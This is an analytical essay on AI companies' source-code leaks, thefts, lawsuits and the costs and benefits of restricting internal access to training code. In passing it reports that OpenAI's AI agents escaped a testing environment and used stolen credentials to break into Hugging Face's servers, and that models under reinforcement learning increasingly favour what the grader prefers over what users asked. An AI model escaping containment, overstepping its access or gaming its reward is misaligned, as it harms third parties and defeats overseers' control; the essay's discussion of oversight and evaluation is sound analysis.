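Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, posted a link to the code at 4:23 a.m. New York time. Within hours, copies had spread across GitHub and thousands of developers were studying them. Anthropic said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and blamed "human error, not a security breach".

The 2026 leak of Claude Code's source code was the second, after an early version exposed its code in February 2025, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). Roy Paz of the security firm LayerX told Nolan that someone seemed to have bypassed the normal release safeguards in 2026, but Anthropic denied this. Limiting which employees could read the code would probably not have prevented either leak, because the release process had to handle the code to send the product to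 customers.

The files contained the harness but no model weights. Competitors could study how Anthropic keeps an agent from getting confused in a long session, when its notes outgrow what the model can usefully read. VentureBeat describes a short index that is always in the model's context. Each line is about 150 characters long and only points to where information is stored. The model opens the notes when it needs them, and searches old transcripts for particular names instead of rereading them. It may update the index only after it has saved a note, so failed attempts don't clutter the memory. Anthropic also instructs the model to treat its memory as a hint and check it against the actual code.

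This is useful engineering, but one paragraph is enough to describe the design, and a competitor can copy it without copying any code. Other parts would take longer to recreate, such as the more than 2,500 lines of code that check commands before the agent runs them.

The leak also showed what Anthropic was planning to release. Dozens of switches in the code controlled features that looked finished but customers couldn't use yet. One feature was an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. Another has Claude review its latest session for lessons it can apply later. Axios considered this roadmap the real news, since outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code. But the features would stop being secret once Anthropic released them, so this loss was temporary.

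Some comments in the code described models that Anthropic was still developing. One version of a model known internally as Capybara made false claims 29% to 30% of the time, up from 16.7% in an earlier version. Without the test that produced these figures, a competitor could learn little more than that Anthropic had a problem, though VentureBeat calls such figures invaluable to competitors. The name was also ambiguous, since VentureBeat took Capybara to be a variant of Claude 4.6, while a draft blog post that Fortune had obtained days earlier described it as a new tier above Anthropic's largest models.

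VentureBeat warned that attackers could now design malicious repositories to trick Claude Code into running commands, but it named no flaw that anyone had found using the leaked code. Its most urgent warning was about an unrelated attack on the same night, in which attackers planted malware in a JavaScript library that Claude Code used. Customers who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during a period of about three hours might have received the malware.

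VentureBeat also called the leak a "$2.5 billion boost" for the race to build better agents. That figure was Claude Code's annualized revenue at the time, a poor measure of what a competitor gained. Customers pay largely for Anthropic's models, which didn't leak. They also didn't need the source code to use Anthropic's harness with someone else's model, as the CyberGym result with GLM-5.3 showed.

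Anthropic doesn't seem to have suffered much from the leak. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred its later model Fable 5 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 for daily work. This is weak evidence, because the model's quality could hide any advantage Anthropic lost in the harness, and Anthropic might have won more customers if the code had stayed private. A rival that learned from the code would also have good legal reasons not to say so.

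### The agents that OpenAI and Google give away

Two of Anthropic's largest competitors had already published the same kind of code on purpose. OpenAI released the source code of its coding agent, Codex CLI, in April 2025, and Google released the source code of Gemini CLI in June. Both licenses let anyone, including Anthropic, use the code in a commercial product.

OpenAI and Google evidently thought they would gain more from users and outside contributors than they would lose to imitators. They charge for the use of their models, which run on their own servers, so a free harness can bring in paying customers. The harness also runs on the customer's computer, where a determined person could reverse-engineer it even if the source code were secret.

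Anthropic may still have been right to keep its own harness closed. Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year, so Anthropic had more to lose than a company trying to attract its first users. A company that publishes its agent can also choose when to add new features to the public code, whereas Anthropic lost control of the timing. The comparison suggests that there is little reason to keep an ordinary harness secret, but that unreleased features may be worth hiding for a few months.

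### Yandex's ranking factors

A leak from Yandex, Russia's largest search company, revealed more about methods. In January 2023 someone posted about 45 gigabytes of its source code on a hacking forum, most of it dating from February 2022. Yandex denied being hacked, and suspicion fell on a former employee.

A search engine ranks pages by scoring them on many factors, such as a page's age, the links that point to it and how often people click on it. The leaked code included a list of 1,922 of these factors with short descriptions. Website owners normally have to guess the factors by changing their pages and watching what happens. After the leak, specialists in search engine optimization, who help websites rank higher, could read the list, and they published analyses within days.

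The list was less useful than it looked. Yandex had marked many of the factors as outdated or unused, and the leak contained few of the trained models that combine the factors into a score. Without those models, someone can know that clicks matter but not how much they matter compared with links. A configuration file from an AI developer could reveal more, because it contains the settings' values as well as their names.

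Yandex is still by far the most popular search engine in Russia, but this is weak evidence of the leak's effect because Google, its main competitor there, stopped selling advertising in Russia in 2022. Website owners, who could use the leaked list of ranking factors to push poor pages up the rankings, were probably a bigger danger than a rival search engine. Yandex could respond by changing the factors, but an AI developer has no similar remedy for a stolen training method.

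### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

Over five days in February 2025, DeepSeek published much of the software infrastructure behind its V3 and R1 models. It released fast kernels for NVIDIA chips, a library that passes data between experts on different chips, a scheduling method that reduces the time chips spend waiting, and a file system for training data. It then described in detail how it serves its models, and reported a theoretical cost of $87,072 a day and theoretical revenue of $562,027 a day.

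DeepSeek used this code in its own work, and a competitor with the same chips could start using it that week. A company can therefore give away valuable code. In return, it may attract researchers, get free improvements from outsiders and encourage other companies to build on its designs. DeepSeek already published its models' weights, so it also lost less by helping others run such models efficiently.

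DeepSeek did not publish its training data, the programs that prepare the data or its complete training framework. It may have considered these its most valuable secrets, which would fit Patel and Han's results on the value of newer data. But companies also keep things private for other reasons. Publishing a collection of web text can invite copyright claims, for example. In April 2025 DeepSeek said it would not publish its entire serving engine because the code depended too much on its internal systems and it lacked the staff to maintain a public version. It promised to contribute individual parts to existing open projects instead.

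A decision to publish code is therefore better evidence of how much its secrecy matters than a decision to withhold it. A developer that publishes a kernel is clearly willing to let competitors have that version, though it may already have a better one. A developer may keep a data filter private because the filter is a secret worth $100 million, because it poses a legal risk, or because nobody has time to clean up the code.

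### Mistral's code for $25,000

The French developer Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, but in May 2026 it lost code it had meant to keep private. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malware in packages from TanStack, a popular collection of free software for building user interfaces. The malware stole passwords and keys from programmers' computers. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that one developer's device was involved and that contaminated versions of the company's own packages were online for about three hours. Mistral found no impact on its infrastructure and closed its investigation on May 14. It did not mention stolen code in this advisory.

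TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 of Mistral's repositories, roughly five gigabytes, for $25,000. It promised to sell them to only one buyer and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought them within a week. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group said the code covered training, fine-tuning, testing and serving. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had got into a code management system, but said the affected data did not belong to its core repositories and the attackers had not compromised its research environments.

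Both accounts could be true. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reproduces 24 of the repository names and notes that the sellers posted no samples or technical proof. Some names, such as "mistral-finetune-internal" and "mistral-inference-internal", resemble packages that Mistral already publishes, so these may be private versions of public software. Others, including "pfizer-rfp-2025" and "website-v3", look like customer projects or office software. None clearly refers to pre-training, though a few, such as "typhoon", are ambiguous. If these 24 are typical of the rest, the theft may have embarrassed Mistral's customers more than it helped its competitors.

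The code would probably have sold for little on a criminal forum even if some of the files were valuable. The sellers asked $25,000, or about $56 per repository, far less than Amodei's $100 million for a few lines. But they were asking what a criminal would pay quickly for files that nobody could inspect first. Mistral's legitimate competitors could make the best use of a training method, but they would risk prosecution by buying it.

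On September 17, someone posted a new offer titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" on a cybercrime forum. Mistral denied that anyone had broken into its systems, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*. The code on sale looked a lot like the code from May, according to Amir (2026) in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*. Australian police had already arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, as alleged core members of TeamPCP on August 26, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). If the second offer was genuine, the arrests had not taken the code out of circulation, and TeamPCP's promise of a single buyer had not protected Mistral.

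The theft apparently did not deter investors. Mistral completed a €3 billion funding round in September, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*. In October it released another model for anyone to download, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Neither event proves that the theft did no harm, because investors consider many other things and a competitor could be using the code secretly. Mistral also has less to lose from such a theft than OpenAI or Anthropic, since rivals can already download and study many of its models.

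### The OpenAI repository

A break-in at OpenAI the following month may have come much closer to valuable training code. Three researchers at Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity startup, used Claude to get in through OpenAI's user forum, then took over an employee's account, which gave them access to the company's internal GitHub environment. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that the repository there contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets" (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*).

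The researchers had built the first version of their attack on June 23. It failed against OpenAI's forum, but the next day Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which soon found a way in. The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI about three hours after they compromised the forum. OpenAI fixed it within 14 hours of the report, and the case became public in September.

Deutscher does not report that the researchers copied any of the secrets, and they had no reason to sell them, so the outcome was about as good for OpenAI as a break-in can be. But it depended on who broke in. A competitor or spy with the same access would not have sent a tip, and could have spent those hours copying files.

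If the Journal's sources were right, the case is also the best public argument for an enclave. The attackers started on a discussion forum, where no training code is needed, and used one employee's account to reach a repository that held some of the company's most valuable methods. Separate access controls for those methods might have limited the attackers to the less sensitive code that an ordinary employee can see. The controls would not have helped if the employee needed the methods for work, and Deutscher does not describe the employee's job.

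### xAI in court

In xAI's lawsuits, the alleged thieves were employees who already had access to the code. Xuechen Li, one of the company's first 20 or so engineers, helped train the chatbot Grok and had access to components across all of xAI's technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of copying confidential files from a work laptop to personal storage on July 25, 2025. Li received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares that same day and resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, Li admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with a lawyer present.

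xAI claimed that the stolen secrets could save competitors "billions in R&D dollars" and years of engineering. It had an obvious interest in a large number, and it described the secrets mostly in general terms, as advanced AI technologies with better features than ChatGPT's. Companies in such cases have a reason to be vague, since a detailed public complaint could give the secret away. On September 2, 2025, the court granted a temporary restraining order against Li, an emergency measure that comes well before any final judgment on whether xAI's account is true.

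That month, xAI also sued OpenAI over the departure of eight employees. It accused two of them of taking source code while in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote (NC Lawyers Weekly, 2026). xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the thefts, or that the former employees used any stolen secrets in their new jobs.

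xAI then filed a more specific complaint. The secrets it listed included the full source code and architecture of Grok, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*, from a law firm that specializes in such disputes. On June 15 Lin dismissed this version too. Lin found that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This time Lin did not let xAI amend its complaint, and called further attempts "futile", according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

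These rulings were about OpenAI's conduct. Lin did not decide whether Li took the code or what it was worth, and xAI's suit against Li is a separate case. The June ruling also does little to stop people from taking secrets they remember to a new employer, since an employer may ask new staff about their previous work without necessarily encouraging theft.

### Why a successful theft could stay invisible

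xAI's difficulty was partly one of evidence. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses how hard it can be to prove that a competitor used a stolen secret inside an AI system. If a company copies a harness, an expert can compare the two programs. If it copies a learning rate or a data filter, the visible result is a model made of billions of numbers, which may contain no recognizable trace of either.

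The owner would need to see the competitor's training code and records. In the United States, it can usually demand them only once its lawsuit is under way and has some factual basis. After the first dismissal, xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused, saying xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The dismissals are therefore weak evidence on whether any of xAI's methods ended up in OpenAI's models.

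No public leak appears to have exposed a leading developer's full training code, though people may have obtained such code without publishing it. xAI alleges that former employees took the complete code for Grok, and the Hacktron researchers reached a repository that reportedly held OpenAI's most valuable methods. Neither case is clear enough to show whether an outsider now has a leading developer's entire recipe.

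The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Anthropic's leak was an accident on a public website, TeamPCP advertised because it wanted a buyer, and Hacktron gained publicity by reporting what it had found. A foreign intelligence service or a competitor with a large cluster would have good reason to keep quiet. A victim that discovers the theft may not announce it either. OpenAI did not announce the 2023 intrusion into its internal messages.

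## What does restricting access to code cost?

Separate access controls might have kept the Hacktron researchers away from OpenAI's most valuable methods. But such controls slow research down even when nobody is trying to steal the code, and they leave fewer people able to notice that something is unsafe.

### Tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times described OpenAI's restrictions in some detail, citing several unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes the report. OpenAI develops its sensitive projects under a system called "tenting", in which it "reads in" particular employees to a project and no one else can access the project's code and data.

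Restricting access can also limit conversation between colleagues. OpenAI built o1 under the codename Strawberry, and only colleagues with access could discuss it with the people working on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* says this rule applied even in the office's communal spaces. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive labs and kept internal systems off the internet unless someone had approved the connection.

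"It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Somebody who needed a single fact about o1 had to get access to all of it or work without it. This is bad for security as well as research, because a manager who wants the work done will be tempted to give people access to everything. The same person said that OpenAI later told more people what they needed to know without telling them other things. This is closer to RAND's example, in which Dr. Chen gets a summary and not the recipe.

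SiliconANGLE reports that tenting slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together, but gives no figure. All three articles draw on the same Financial Times story, so they don't confirm one another. OpenAI developed the method behind o1, one of the most valuable of 2024, inside a tent, so tenting can't have severely hampered the work. But DeepSeek had a similar method four months after o1's release, so tenting didn't give OpenAI much of a lead after that.

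### Where the time goes

Compartments would probably hurt debugging first. When the loss kept jumping during the training of DeepSeek's V4, the cause could have been bad data, the optimizer, the architecture or a broken chip. The engineers traced it to the expert layers. An engineer who is allowed to read only the optimizer's code can show that the optimizer works, but then has to hand the problem to somebody else while the cluster sits idle. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, so one extra day of searching would cost about as much as a method with *m* = 1.11 saves on a $50 million run.

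Compartments also keep teams from learning about each other's failed experiments. A team that can't read another team's logs may spend weeks on an idea the other team has already ruled out. This wastes computing power as well as time, and computing power may be scarcer, since AI labs spend most of their computing budgets on experiments.

Missed combinations of methods are harder to see because nobody thought of them. Results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that combinations matter, because the changes they tested produced a far smaller gain together than their separate gains would imply. Some of the changes must have been fixing the same weakness. A company can discover this overlap only by testing its methods together. Two teams that can't see each other's code could each spend months on what is effectively the same improvement.

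Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think restricting access is particularly difficult in AI. Researchers across a team often need access to training insights because they have to implement and keep adjusting them. The strictest protection in the RAND study would bar anyone from working in more than one top compartment, but AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

AI agents increase what a developer loses by restricting access to code. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more of them. Researchers in an enclave that shut out these assistants would lose much of that gain. A frontier developer can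 avoid this by running its own model inside the enclave. But an agent that can read only one compartment will miss the same connections a person would, and an agent that can read all of them may repeat one team's secrets to another.

### Groves, Oppenheimer and the colloquium

Scientists and security officers had this argument during the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their job required. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves claimed this improved efficiency as well as security, because it made people "stick to their knitting".

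Many of the scientists disagreed. The physicist Edward Condon, associate director of the Los Alamos laboratory, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks. He told Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, that the security policy meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

Oppenheimer got Groves to accept a compromise at Los Alamos. Inside the laboratory, the scientific staff could talk freely about their work, and they met at a weekly colloquium to hear what other groups were doing. Groves disliked the colloquium but let it continue. In return, the staff lived behind a guarded fence on a remote mesa in New Mexico, where the army censored their mail and restricted their travel. The laboratory was in effect one large compartment. An AI developer could arrange an enclave the same way, with a strong boundary around the people who need to share ideas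 and few barriers between them.

Not everyone at Los Alamos benefited from the openness at first. Richard Feynman took over a group of technicians who ran calculations on punch-card machines. The army hadn't told them what the numbers were for. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he recalls getting permission to give them a lecture about the bomb, after which they began inventing better procedures and working at night without supervision. The group had taken nine months to solve its first three problems, and it solved the next nine in three months, which is nine times as fast. Feynman told this story decades later, and the change of manager may explain some of the speedup, but it's plausible that people improve a calculation more readily once they know what it's for.

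The openness also had a drawback, because free discussion helped a spy learn about other people's work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. But Fuchs worked on implosion, the technique that sets off this kind of bomb, so even very strict compartments would have left the most important secret within his reach.

### What economists have measured

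We can't know how the Manhattan Project would have gone without compartmentalization, but economists have studied how secrecy affected other inventions. During World War II, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep the contents of more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The government lifted nearly all of these orders when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Daniel Gross, 2023) found that the orders reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones. The orders also seem to have kept the sensitive technology out of public view.

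In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Heidi Williams (2013) studied the effects of a milder restriction. The company Celera sequenced many human genes before the public Human Genome Project did. It sold access to its data and barred users from sharing it until the public project had sequenced the same genes. Williams estimated that this reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20% to 30%.

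Both studies measured the effect on outsiders. The loss is probably smaller inside an AI developer, because colleagues can ask to join a project, though they won't ask about a method they don't know exists.

Some evidence also supports Groves. *Open Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani, 2015) reports an experiment in which programmers competed to write an algorithm for a problem in computational biology. When the programmers could see one another's unfinished solutions, they improved existing approaches efficiently but experimented less with different ones. Some separation between teams might therefore help a company try more approaches. It could get this benefit without permanent compartments by letting two teams work apart for a few months and then compare results.

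### Eighteen days a year

The experts in the RAND study disagreed sharply about whether costly security measures were worth the price for a particular company. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive. In a related dispute about soundproof rooms and shielded buildings, some of the cybersecurity specialists doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most of the experts from the intelligence world considered them essential against foreign states.

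A rough calculation can at least show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that the efficiency of a company's methods triples each year and that restrictions slow its research by 5%. After a year, the company has made 0.95 years of progress, so its efficiency has grown by a factor of 3^0.95, or 2.84, instead of 3. The shortfall is

3 / 3^0.95 = 3^0.05 ≈ 1.06

Each year that the restrictions last, the company in effect gives up one modest insight, with *m* = 1.06. This sets it back by 5% of a year, or 18 days, however fast the field is moving. The method with *m* = 1.11 was worth five weeks, so the restrictions would have to keep one such method from a rival about every two years to make up for this loss.

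This comparison treats a day that a rival gains as equal to a day that the company loses. In one respect, that understates the case for open access, because a slowdown sets a company back against all its competitors, while a theft usually helps only the thief. On the other hand, a thief who copies a repository gets many methods at once.

The gain from copying everything has a limit, though. A rival that steals all the company's methods only draws level in methods, so it can't gain more time than the company was ahead. Take a lead of four months, roughly the recent lag of open models, and one theft of the code every five years, the rate assumed earlier. A perfect enclave would then save an average of

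0.2 × 4 months = 0.8 months a year

or about 24 days. That would justify a slowdown of 5% but not one of 10%. If thefts happened only once in ten years, the enclave would save 12 days and wouldn't justify either. A company with a longer lead has more to protect, and a government worried about a military rival might count each lost day as much more serious than the company does.

The 5% is an assumption, and the result also depends on how much of the company it applies to. If an enclave slows only a tenth of the research by 5%, the company loses less than two days a year. Narrow restrictions can therefore cause little delay even when the people working under them find them annoying.

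The faster a company is progressing, the more efficiency it loses to the same percentage slowdown. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the Anthropic assessment thought the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. If the efficiency of a company's methods also improved at twice the assumed pace, tripling every six months, a 5% slowdown would reduce each year's efficiency gain by a factor of 9^0.05, or 1.12.

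### Fewer people who could notice a danger

The calculation leaves out safety. Feynman also recalls that the army told staff very little about the physics of what they were making at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that purified uranium for the bomb. The physicist Emilio Segrè came from Los Alamos to sort out a problem with the plant's measurements and saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. The officers in charge knew how much purified uranium a bomb needed, but not that a far smaller amount can start a deadly reaction in solution, because water slows neutrons down. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain this, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

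At an AI developer, the equivalent danger might be in the code that rewards a model during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI that found that, as this training goes on, models can increasingly favor what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. An engineer who reads the reward code might notice why. But a company that wants to protect its training methods has good reason to compartmentalize that code so that fewer engineers can read it.

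Outsiders can't make up for restricted access to code by testing the finished model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before a release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo earns its money from evaluations, so it benefits if companies agree, but the timing supports its argument.

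Restrictions also limit what outsiders may publish. METR saw a good deal at Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics. It could share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

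According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions left others less able to check METR's work, but defended them by saying that competitors could use the details to speed up their own research. If so, Anthropic was protecting the kind of knowledge that Amodei had said was worth $100 million. Readers can't check McCandlish's claim about competitors either without seeing the redacted evidence.

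Earlier reviews went more smoothly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in the text. That report examined whether AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers. The November assessment examined how quickly Anthropic's research was improving, and the best evidence for that is likely to overlap with the research itself. Secrecy and oversight therefore conflict most when the safety question is about research methods.

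### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which also gives the researchers' account, reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but didn't explain what the researchers had done.

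Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI had objected to how he did it. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also warned in the letter that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety.

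Both accounts are plausible, and the evidence that would decide between them may be confidential. A company can't protect its methods if each employee decides alone what outsiders may see. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, a researcher who sees colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an evaluator may tell the next evaluator less. Clear rules agreed in advance would help with both problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the basic measures for securing insights, so they evidently don't regard it as a threat to secrecy.

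### Letting reviewers in

Defenders of compartments can reply that a compartment excludes people who don't need the information, and a safety reviewer does need it. METR's work at Anthropic supports this. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in a private version of its report it allowed that the speed might have more than doubled. METR read the private version and, according to Brinsa, calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of Anthropic's main indicators, which readers of the public version could hardly have done. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

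Companies have started to admit reviewers on a larger scale. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, such as details of its computing and training, so it lets evaluators see this information and report their conclusions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations in November. The organizations may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what an evaluation needs. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI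 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they offer less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

Reviewers add some risk, since an attacker could take over their accounts and a rival could try to hire them for what they remember about the code. Adding six reviewers hardly matters in a repository that thousands of employees can read, but it increases the number of people in a compartment of 20 by 30%. The added risk may still be worth accepting if the code inside determines how a powerful model behaves.

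Reviewers also can't fully replace many colleagues who understand the work. OpenAI bases its assessors' access on the questions they are there to answer, whereas Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge about the measurements and noticed the tank because he happened to walk past it.

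## Which code justifies an enclave, and which does not?

An enclave around the whole codebase is a heavy burden and gives poor protection, while one around a small part of the research adds little burden, so a developer has to choose what goes inside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that choice to each company but describe six properties of an insight that can help a company decide.

### Six properties and one more question

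Four of the properties affect how easily an insight gets out. Size is the amount of information in it, which can range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people who need it for their work. Medium is the form it takes, such as code, a document, a slide or a researcher's memory. Observability is how much of it outsiders can work out from the product's behavior.

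The other two affect its value to a thief. Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life depends on how soon a better method replaces it and how soon a rival finds it independently.

For code, it also matters whether customers already have a copy. If they do, restricting which employees can read it achieves almost nothing.

Size is the hardest property to apply, because locking code away does little to protect the small insights that seem to need an enclave most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that small insights are harder to secure. Anyone can remember them, so limiting how many people have access matters more than making the enclave harder to break into.

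A company can start by ruling out code that customers have or that outsiders can easily infer. For the rest, it can ask how much a rival would gain, and whether the rival would be likely to get that advantage by copying code. It then has to weigh the answers against how much work the restriction would slow down.

The earlier estimates give a rough rule for that last step. With a lead of four months and one theft every five years, a perfect enclave around all the code saved about 24 days a year, while slowing all research by 5% cost about 18. Suppose that one class of code holds a share *v* of the value of the company's methods, and that closing it slows a share *r* of the research by 5%. Closing it saves 24*v* days and costs 18*r* days, so it pays off if

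*v* / *r* > 18/24 = 0.75

If settings and experiment results hold half the value and closing them slows a fifth of the research, the ratio is 2.5. If the training framework holds a tenth of the value and four-fifths of the research depends on it, the ratio is 0.125. These shares are guesses, and methods overlap, so their values don't add up neatly. But the ratios are so far apart that even badly wrong guesses could leave both answers unchanged. Closing the settings would still make sense if restrictions slowed the work by 10%, which would double the threshold to 1.5.

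### Recipes, data and results

Unreleased training recipes are the clearest case for an enclave. Nobody can memorize a whole recipe, customers can't see most of its settings, and few engineers need the full set at once. Many settings suit only one architecture and model size, but leading developers build fairly similar models, so a rival could often adapt a stolen setting.

The code that filters and mixes training data may be an even better candidate for an enclave, because good data helps models with very different architectures. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer data improved efficiency more than newer model recipes did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list filtering programs as examples of insights, along with systems in which models write training examples for other models. A filter can contain hundreds of small decisions that no customer could reconstruct from a chatbot's answers.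 The programs that download web pages and strip out formatting are much more ordinary, and a company can leave them outside the enclave.

In reinforcement learning, the software that starts sandboxes and collects results is often generic. The tasks, graders and reward rules are more valuable, and customers can't see them. This code belongs in an enclave, with safety reviewers on the access list to check what behavior the rewards encourage.

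Scaling results show how a model's performance changes with its size, its data and the computation spent on it. They are very valuable because a company can use them to decide how to spend its next billion dollars, and very easy to leak because they may fit into a sentence, as Hoffmann and colleagues' correction does. Limiting access to 20 people protects them fairly well, but a list of 500 hardly protects them at all. Most engineers need only the decision that follows from the results, such as the size of the next model. Records of failed experiments belong in the same restricted store, although other teams should get a short notice of what failed so that they don't repeat it.

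The architecture definition is a relatively weak candidate for an enclave. It's short, and the people who write chip code and serving software for the model have to know it. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of it, and anyone who obtains the weights can learn much of it from them. An enclave makes sense during development, but after release the company should expect the main design to get out, and publishing the weights reveals most of it.

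### Code that can stay open inside the company

Apps, client libraries and harnesses that run on customers' computers clearly don't justify an enclave. An enclave probably wouldn't have prevented the Claude Code leak. Unreleased features deserve some protection, but customers will see them in a few months, so an ordinary private repository for the product team is enough.

Billing systems, login pages and office tools contain no training methods. They may contain passwords and flaws, which a company has to remove whether or not it hides the code. The UK Government Digital Service sets a minimum standard for departments to meet before they publish code. According to *Open by Default After AI*, by the open-source security industry foundation OpenSSF, the standard includes a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, no credentials in the code, automated handling of vulnerabilities and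 deadlines for fixes. OpenSSF argues that closing a repository "feels decisive" but is not a security control. That claim is too strong for code containing a fraud threshold or an unreleased recipe, but it's about right for a billing system. Meeting the UK standard for internal code improves a company's security more than moving that code into an enclave would.

Copies of open-source projects should also stay outside the enclave, both because anyone can download the originals and because outside code could bring attackers closer to the secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that flaws in version-control software may let a malicious repository run code on a computer as soon as someone copies it there. They recommend copying unfamiliar projects onto a system separate from the one that holds the company's insights. If engineers modify an open-source project in a valuable way, the company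 can keep just the modification in the enclave.

### The middle cases

A company should let its technical staff read its training framework. The framework is expensive to write and useful to steal, which is a real argument for closing it, but nearly everyone who trains a model has to work with it. Researchers have also published many of the methods it contains for dividing a model over thousands of chips and for saving memory, for instance by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. The company should move any unusual methods into separate files.

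Chip-level code can also be worth a lot. If better kernels let the same chips do 10% more work per hour, they save about $91 million on a $1 billion run, as much as a method with *m* = 1.1. However, engineers write a kernel for a particular kind of chip, so a rival with different chips would have to rewrite much of it. DeepSeek evidently thought it could safely publish some of its best kernels. The exception is a kernel for an unreleased architecture, because a reader can learn from it what the architecture does.

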